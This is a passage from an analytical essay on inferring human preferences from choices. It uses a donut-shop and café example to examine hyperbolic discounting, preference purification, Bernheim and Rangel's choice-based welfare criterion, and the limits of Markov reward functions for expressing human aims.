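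The model also gave temptation a lower score, because a naive planner makes the donut stop only if the café's utility is higher than the donut store's but not by much. Many more combinations of utilities fit the walk if the person prefers the second donut store to the first.

The model and the participants agreed on which three of the four kinds of explanation scored highest, but for each walk this would happen by chance one time in four, since it only requires agreeing on which kind scored lowest. The written explanations are more informative, because they show that people suggest false beliefs and temptation as explanations without being prompted.

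The third experiment came closest to testing inferred preferences. Fifty people saw the same three walks that were given to the model, two to a donut store and one to the café, and said which place the walker preferred. Of the fifty, 54% chose the café, while the model gave it a probability of 0.59.

Evans and colleagues report a margin of 7 points around the 54%. This range, from 47% to 61%, includes the 50% expected from guessing. For 27 people out of 50, 7 points is about one standard error. The usual 95% margin is about 14 points, which gives a range of 40% to 68%. A fair coin comes up heads at least 27 times in 50 tosses about a third of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a majority of people would infer a preference for the café.

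About half of the participants didn't answer "donuts", which counts against the idea that everyone treats the most frequent choice as the preferred one. If everyone did, nearly all of them should have given that answer. Some may have recognised the long detour as an attempt to avoid temptation, while others may have guessed. A second group that saw the same three meals without the detour would have helped to separate these explanations.

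The closeness of 54% and 0.59 is also less meaningful than it looks, because 54% is a share of people and 0.59 is a degree of confidence. If all 50 participants had agreed with the model that the café was 59% likely to be the favourite, all 50 should have answered "café". The two numbers are comparable only if people answer at random in proportion to their confidence, or if their opinions happen to vary so that the share favouring the café matches the model's confidence.

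### Passing both tests with the wrong preference

In the earlier example, a naive hyperbolic discounter who prefers the café and a person who doesn't discount and slightly prefers donuts both buy a donut on 62% of their visits to the corner. If a researcher records one of them and holds back some visits for testing, the models of the two people predict those visits equally well.

The researcher then shows the walks to a panel of observers. If most of them attribute the walks to temptation and say that the person prefers the café, the hyperbolic model matches their judgement and the other model doesn't. But the person may actually have a slight preference for donuts. In that case, the hyperbolic model has predicted the choices and matched the observers' judgement but got the preference wrong.

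Agreement with observers can't reveal such a mistake, because the comparison doesn't include the person's actual preference. The maze correlations compare a model's ratings with participants' ratings, so they would be just as high if every alien had been heading somewhere else. Suppose the alien that went around the wall had wanted B but hadn't noticed the gap. The participants and the model would both make the same mistake of taking the detour as evidence against B.

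How much observers' mistakes matter depends on what the model is for. Baker and colleagues want to explain how observers think, so their model should reproduce those mistakes. Evans and colleagues want to infer what people value. They use observers' judgements as a standard because they assume people judge preferences well in simple, familiar situations, but they list finding an alternative as a priority for further work.

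Choices in a different situation can expose some mistakes that both tests miss. For example, the hyperbolic discounter and the slight donut-lover order differently when they have to choose meals well in advance. A researcher who held back these orders for testing, instead of more visits to the corner, could find out which model was wrong.

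## Is the inferred utility function what the person prefers?

Suppose the advance orders show that the naive hyperbolic planner with k = 1 is the right model of the person at the corner. Its utility function assigns 5.5 to the donuts and 10 to the café's food. Whether the person therefore prefers the café depends on what a utility function describes, and the people who fit these models disagree about that.

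### A summary, a cause or a standard

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, with no reference to mental states. Economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but a milder version of the idea survives. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, treat utility as a construct that helps economists organise what they know about behaviour and predict choices they haven't observed. On this reading, U and k together compactly describe a person who chooses donuts at the corner but the café's food when ordering ahead, and there is no further question about which meal they really prefer.

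Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, argues that preference cannot be defined by choice, because choices also depend on beliefs. Someone who buys donuts because they wrongly think the café has closed may still prefer the café. For Hausman, a preference is a "total subjective comparative evaluation", a mental ranking based on everything the person considers relevant. Cognitive scientists who invert planning models also usually treat utilities as mental causes of behaviour. Evans and colleagues call the undiscounted utilities the person's preferences and treat discounting as a bias in how the person acts on them.

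These two views of the mind imply different preferences in the café example. If a preference has to include everything that motivates the person apart from beliefs and constraints, then it includes the pull of a donut they can have immediately. At the corner, the total evaluation is 5.5 for donuts and 5 for the café, so the person prefers donuts there. Evans and colleagues use the word "preference" for the 10, which is only one ingredient of the evaluation.

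The third reading takes U as a measure of what is good for the person. Economists rely on it when they use fitted utilities to work out who gains from a tax reform. Rawat and Rust list this use among the main reasons for inferring preferences. Hausman accepts that preferences are often good evidence of well-being, but denies that well-being consists in satisfying them. People sometimes knowingly act against their own interests or want things because of false beliefs. Evans (2015), in *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, distinguishes actual preferences from informed ones, and things people want for their own sake from things they want as a means. If the person likes the café only because they think its food is healthy, and it isn't, the model can be right about the 10 even though the café is bad for them.

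Choice alone can't support this third reading, even for a perfectly rational person. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) gives a deliberately absurd example of someone who always chooses cake over a painful death. Their behaviour is consistent with liking death best of all, provided that somebody else imposes it without giving them a say. Nobody believes this, but no choice could refute it, because making a choice means having a say. Anyone who infers from a person's choice that giving them the chosen option is good for them assumes that having the choice doesn't change how they rank the options.

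### The utility from far away and the utility at the corner

The best argument for the undiscounted utilities is that the person agrees with them most of the time. The person ranks the café first at home and halfway along the main street, and ranks the donuts above it only at the corner.

This argument works less well when the delays are longer. Suppose the choice is between a meal worth 5.5 and another worth 6 that arrives 99 steps later. The undiscounted utilities favour waiting, but with k = 1, the person prefers to wait only if they choose more than 1,088 steps before the first meal. In general, a hyperbolic discounter's ranking approaches the undiscounted one as the options move further into the future. It's not obvious why this limiting ranking should override the rankings the person has when the options are closer.

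The conclusion about which meal the person prefers also depends on which discount curve the modeller picked. Many economists who use the quasi-hyperbolic model treat β as the bias and keep γ, a standard that Bernheim and Rangel call the long-run criterion. With γ = 0.99, the later meal is worth 6 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about 2.2, so the earlier meal is better by this criterion. The hyperbolic model has no γ, so setting k to 0 to remove the bias also removes all discounting. Two models that fit the same few choices about donuts can therefore imply different preferences once the bias is removed.

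Bernheim and Rangel describe a dispute over whether to trust a person's earlier or later choice, without taking a side. Some people trust the earlier choice because it comes before the temptation. Others trust the later one because they think a choice made at a distance is too intellectual, and only someone about to eat a donut properly appreciates it. Both sides accept the same record of choices, so that record can't settle the dispute.

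### The inner rational agent

Setting k to 0 and treating what remains as the person's preferences is an example of what economists call preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this procedure makes sense only if each person contains a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts its instructions. Although psychologists have theories about the shell, nobody has a theory of how the agent inside comes to have complete and consistent preferences.

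The difficulty is clearest when choices conflict and neither looks like the mistake. In a 1990 experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups faced the same outcomes, so the gap seems irrational, but it doesn't show that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low.

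To test whether better reasoning would help, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control, and ask whether the position of the cake would still affect him.

1. If his reasons show that fruit is better, he takes the fruit wherever it is.
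2. But the facts about health and enjoyment may not add up to a ranking. No known principle of reasoning guarantees that they do.
3. In that case he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and acting on the feeling contradicts nothing he believes. His choices can then depend on the display, as Joe's do.
4. If we insist that a rational person must have a ranking, SuperReasoner can make one up. But an arbitrary ranking that an imaginary person would have invented is hardly something Joe has had all along.

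On the café map, SuperReasoner would have the self-control to walk past the donuts if he judged that he should. But the argument doesn't establish whether he would make that judgment, because he has the same appetite as everyone else, and logic doesn't settle how much it should matter that a pleasure is immediate.

Infante and colleagues also explain why economists are drawn to the idea of an inner agent. Behavioural models usually start from a standard utility function and add a parameter, such as k. This is a sensible way to improve predictions, but it makes the standard case look like a description of the person without their errors. The formula describes people's choices, not the reasoning behind them. Someone who buys a donut, for example, hasn't tried to add up undiscounted utilities and made a mistake.

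The objection is weaker for other biases. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake when it pays more than it needs to for identical electricity, because everyone can agree on the ranking of prices. Someone who walks to a café that has closed makes a similar mistake. They wanted a meal and didn't get one, so we can identify the mistake without assuming an inner agent.

### Finding mistakes without an inner agent

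Köszegi and Rabin try to extend this kind of case. They look for a bet that reveals what a person believes, compare the belief with the facts, and then look for a theory of preferences and mistakes that explains the bet and as much other behaviour as possible. In the café example, we could offer the person, while they are still at home, a small payment for correctly naming the meal they will choose. A naive planner without noise names the café and then buys donuts. The payment is too small to change their mind at the corner if it is worth less than 1 in utility and is handed over with the café's food. Unless they wanted to miss out on the payment, they wrongly believed they would choose the café.

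The method finds no mistake in the sophisticated planner with the same U and k, because that planner would bet correctly. Yet the planner's ranking still reverses between home and the corner. So the bet detects naivety, not present bias, and doesn't show which ranking to respect.

Noise also weakens the test. A noisy naive planner sometimes walks on to the café, so they might bet that they will to give themselves a reason to do it. If so, losing the bet wouldn't reveal a false belief. Köszegi and Rabin say they haven't found a way to elicit beliefs in such cases.

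Köszegi and Rabin also acknowledge a deeper problem, that one revealed mistake can have two explanations with opposite implications. A pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetics, and would commit to this now if she could. During labour she asks for them. Perhaps she couldn't imagine the pain beforehand, so her later choice is the one to respect. Or perhaps the earlier choice was her considered wish, and she lacked the self-control to carry it out. The donut example allows the same two explanations, because someone at home may forget how good donuts smell. Köszegi and Rabin answer that economists can look for predictions that distinguish the theories, as they do everywhere else. The poor-foresight model described earlier gives one such prediction, since a person who merely forgot the smell would have no reason to take a detour.

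Infante and colleagues criticise Hausman by name, and he replied in *On the Econ within* (2016). He questions their view of what policy should aim at and their claims that purified preferences have no psychological basis and little supporting evidence. One of his examples is a person who cares about their health, sometimes binges on sugar and regrets it afterwards. He argues that we can conclude they would choose fruit if they were consistent, without supposing that any part of them is perfectly rational. This seems right when the person's other attitudes all favour the same choice. But we can't use it to work out what someone prefers in the mug example, or when they enjoy the donut and have no regrets.

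Some evidence suggests that people want to be consistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked participants which axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries. When their choices violated axioms they had selected, many revised the choices to fit, so the axioms aren't just imposed by theorists. But a person can reconcile two conflicting choices by changing either one. Infante and colleagues point out that when the statistician Leonard Savage found that his own choices broke his axioms, he reversed one choice after some reflection and could as reasonably have reversed the other.

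### A criterion built only from choices

Bernheim and Rangel avoid hidden utilities altogether. They separate the options from the "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that affect the choice but that somebody choosing on the person's behalf should ignore, such as the time of the decision. Their criterion is

x P* y if and only if the person never chooses y when x is available

under any ancillary condition that the analyst accepts as relevant. P* can be silent about many pairs, but they prove that it never goes round in a circle. Any other criterion that never overrules an accepted choice is silent about at least as much.

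If the person on the café map chooses without noise, P* ranks both meals above going hungry. It doesn't rank the meals against each other, because the person chooses the café's food when ordering ahead and the donuts at the corner. A helper relying on P* would know to provide lunch but not which meal to choose. To rank the meals, the analyst has to exclude one of the choices from the record, which again requires deciding which self to trust. Bernheim and Rangel think analysts should at least make such exclusions openly and give objective reasons where they can.

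The criterion is hard to apply to the planners in this field. A softmax planner gives every option some chance of being chosen, so "never chooses y" is never true and P* ranks nothing. To use the criterion, the modeller must first decide which choices were slips, or treat the hidden shocks as real changes in the options' value that day. Bernheim and Rangel take the second approach to hunger, counting it among the circumstances that matter to welfare.

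### Aims that no utility function on the given states can express

Besides the difficulty of choosing among utility functions, sometimes no suitable function exists. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers tasks defined by a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies or a partial ranking of whole histories. It proves that each kind includes tasks that cannot be expressed by assigning a utility to each state and action, and gives efficient algorithms for finding a suitable function or establishing that none exists.

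A simple case has two states, lunch and dinner. At each meal the person goes to the café or the donut shop, and they want only to visit both, in either order. They prefer café then donuts to the café twice, so donuts must have the higher utility at dinner. But they also prefer donuts then café to donuts twice, so the café must have the higher utility at dinner, which is a contradiction.

Skalse and Abate found similar limits in another paper, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2023). They show that a single utility function can't express most attitudes to risk in the total, or most ways of balancing several objectives. The main exception for balancing objectives is a fixed weighted sum. Two more people with the same lunches and dinners illustrate this. The first cares about the square root of the day's total, a standard way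 to represent caution. For this person, a donut is always worth 4, while the café's dish of the day is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. The second gets one unit of health from each café meal and one unit of pleasure from each donut, and wants the smaller of the two totals to be as large as possible.

| Lunch, then dinner | Wants variety | Cautious: expected square root of total | Balanced: smaller of health and pleasure |
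|---|---|---|---|
| Café, café | Unacceptable | 2.70 | 0 |
| Café, donuts | Acceptable | 2.87 | 1 |
| Donuts, café | Acceptable | 2.87 | 1 |
| Donuts, donuts | Unacceptable | 2.83 | 0 |

In every column, the two mixed routines beat the other two, so the same short proof rules out a utility function.

A modeller who doesn't notice will still infer a utility function. Suppose the person who wants variety picks lunch by tossing a coin and has the other meal for dinner, so they go to each place half the time at each meal. The fitted softmax planner has equal utilities everywhere and predicts that the person will eat the same thing twice on half of all days, which they never do.

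All three aims can be expressed if the state includes what happened at lunch. The failure therefore lies as much in how the modeller described the situation as in the idea of utility. But the modeller has to know what to add. For example, if a person is cautious about the total over a year, the state has to include the running total.

"Modal" aims, such as always being able to get home, concern what could happen. A modeller can give high utility to the places from which home is reachable, but has to work out those places again whenever a road closes.

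Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a person's ranking of possible futures must be like for a Markov utility to represent it. Four of their conditions are the usual ones for expected utility. The person can compare any two prospects, never ranks them in a circle, doesn't change a ranking when both prospects are mixed with the same third one, and has no prospect so good or bad that small probabilities of it outweigh everything else. The fifth is about time. In terms of the value u of a future, it requires that for any first step t and any futures A and B,

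u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it. (Bowling and colleagues let γ depend on the step.)

The hyperbolic planner fails this condition. At the corner, donuts beat the café by 5.5 − 5 = 0.5. One step earlier, the difference is 2.75 − 3.33 = −0.58, and multiplying 0.5 by a positive γ cannot give a negative number. So the 5.5 and the 10 describe the person only together with k and an account of what the person expects to do later. They are not a utility function that the person maximises in the ordinary sense.

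### Values that don't fit on one scale

Adding detail to the state doesn't help when people can't compare their options. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people may hold values with no common measure, and that assigning each outcome a single number hides this.

Suppose someone has to choose between a job near their parents and a job abroad, and is equally likely to take either. Under a softmax model, this means the two jobs have equal utility. We can test this by adding a bonus to the job abroad that is big enough to raise the log odds by 2 between two otherwise identical jobs. If the original jobs were equally good, the person should now go abroad 88% of the time. If they are still equally likely to take either, they weren't indifferent. A set of utility functions can represent such a person, with one option better than another only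 when every function in the set agrees, much like P*. This describes the person more accurately, but a planner that has to pick a job still needs another rule to choose.

The other part of the argument is that people construct preferences out of values, norms and reasons, many of which they share with others. Someone may walk past the donuts because they promised to eat with a friend. The utility of 10 measures how strongly this moves them but not why, so the modeller's prediction will be wrong on the day the friend cancels. A modeller can add the promise to the state, as with lunch, but may never be able to tell from choices alone that there was a promise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected could agree on, instead of trying to match preferences.

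### Utility as a tool

Many modellers would say that this is too much to require of U. For them, a fitted utility function is adequate if it predicts how often a bus company will replace engines at a new price, whether or not it describes what Harold Zurcher was thinking. *What Preferences Really Are* (Angner, 2018) argues that preferences in economics don't need an explicit definition of the kind Hausman offers.

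Infante and colleagues offer a similar option, which they call regularisation, to people who want to keep using purified preferences. A model of unemployment might assume that every job seeker has one home. Some real job seekers have two homes and some have none, so the researcher assigns each of them an address by some reasonable rule, without claiming to have discovered where they truly live. Similarly, a doctor with an unconscious patient could adjust the patient's conflicting survey answers until they are consistent enough to calculate with. Regularisation needs no inner agent, because it doesn't claim to correct anybody's errors.

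I find this defence convincing for prediction, where the bus company can check the tool against what happens over the next few years. It is less useful for an assistant that orders somebody's lunch, because that tool should be judged by whether the person is better off. Judging that relies on the third reading of utility, which the defence was supposed to make unnecessary. If one reasonable way of tidying up the record favours donuts and another favours the café's food, the choice of meal depends on which convention is used.

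Infante and colleagues mention an alternative, Sugden's opportunity criterion, which means respecting people's choices regardless of the preferences behind them. Following this criterion, the assistant would keep both meals available and let the person decide. That suits the naive planner, who never asks for anything else. But the sophisticated planner takes the longer street to keep the donuts out of reach. Respecting the choice they made at home means letting them lose the choice they would have had at the corner.
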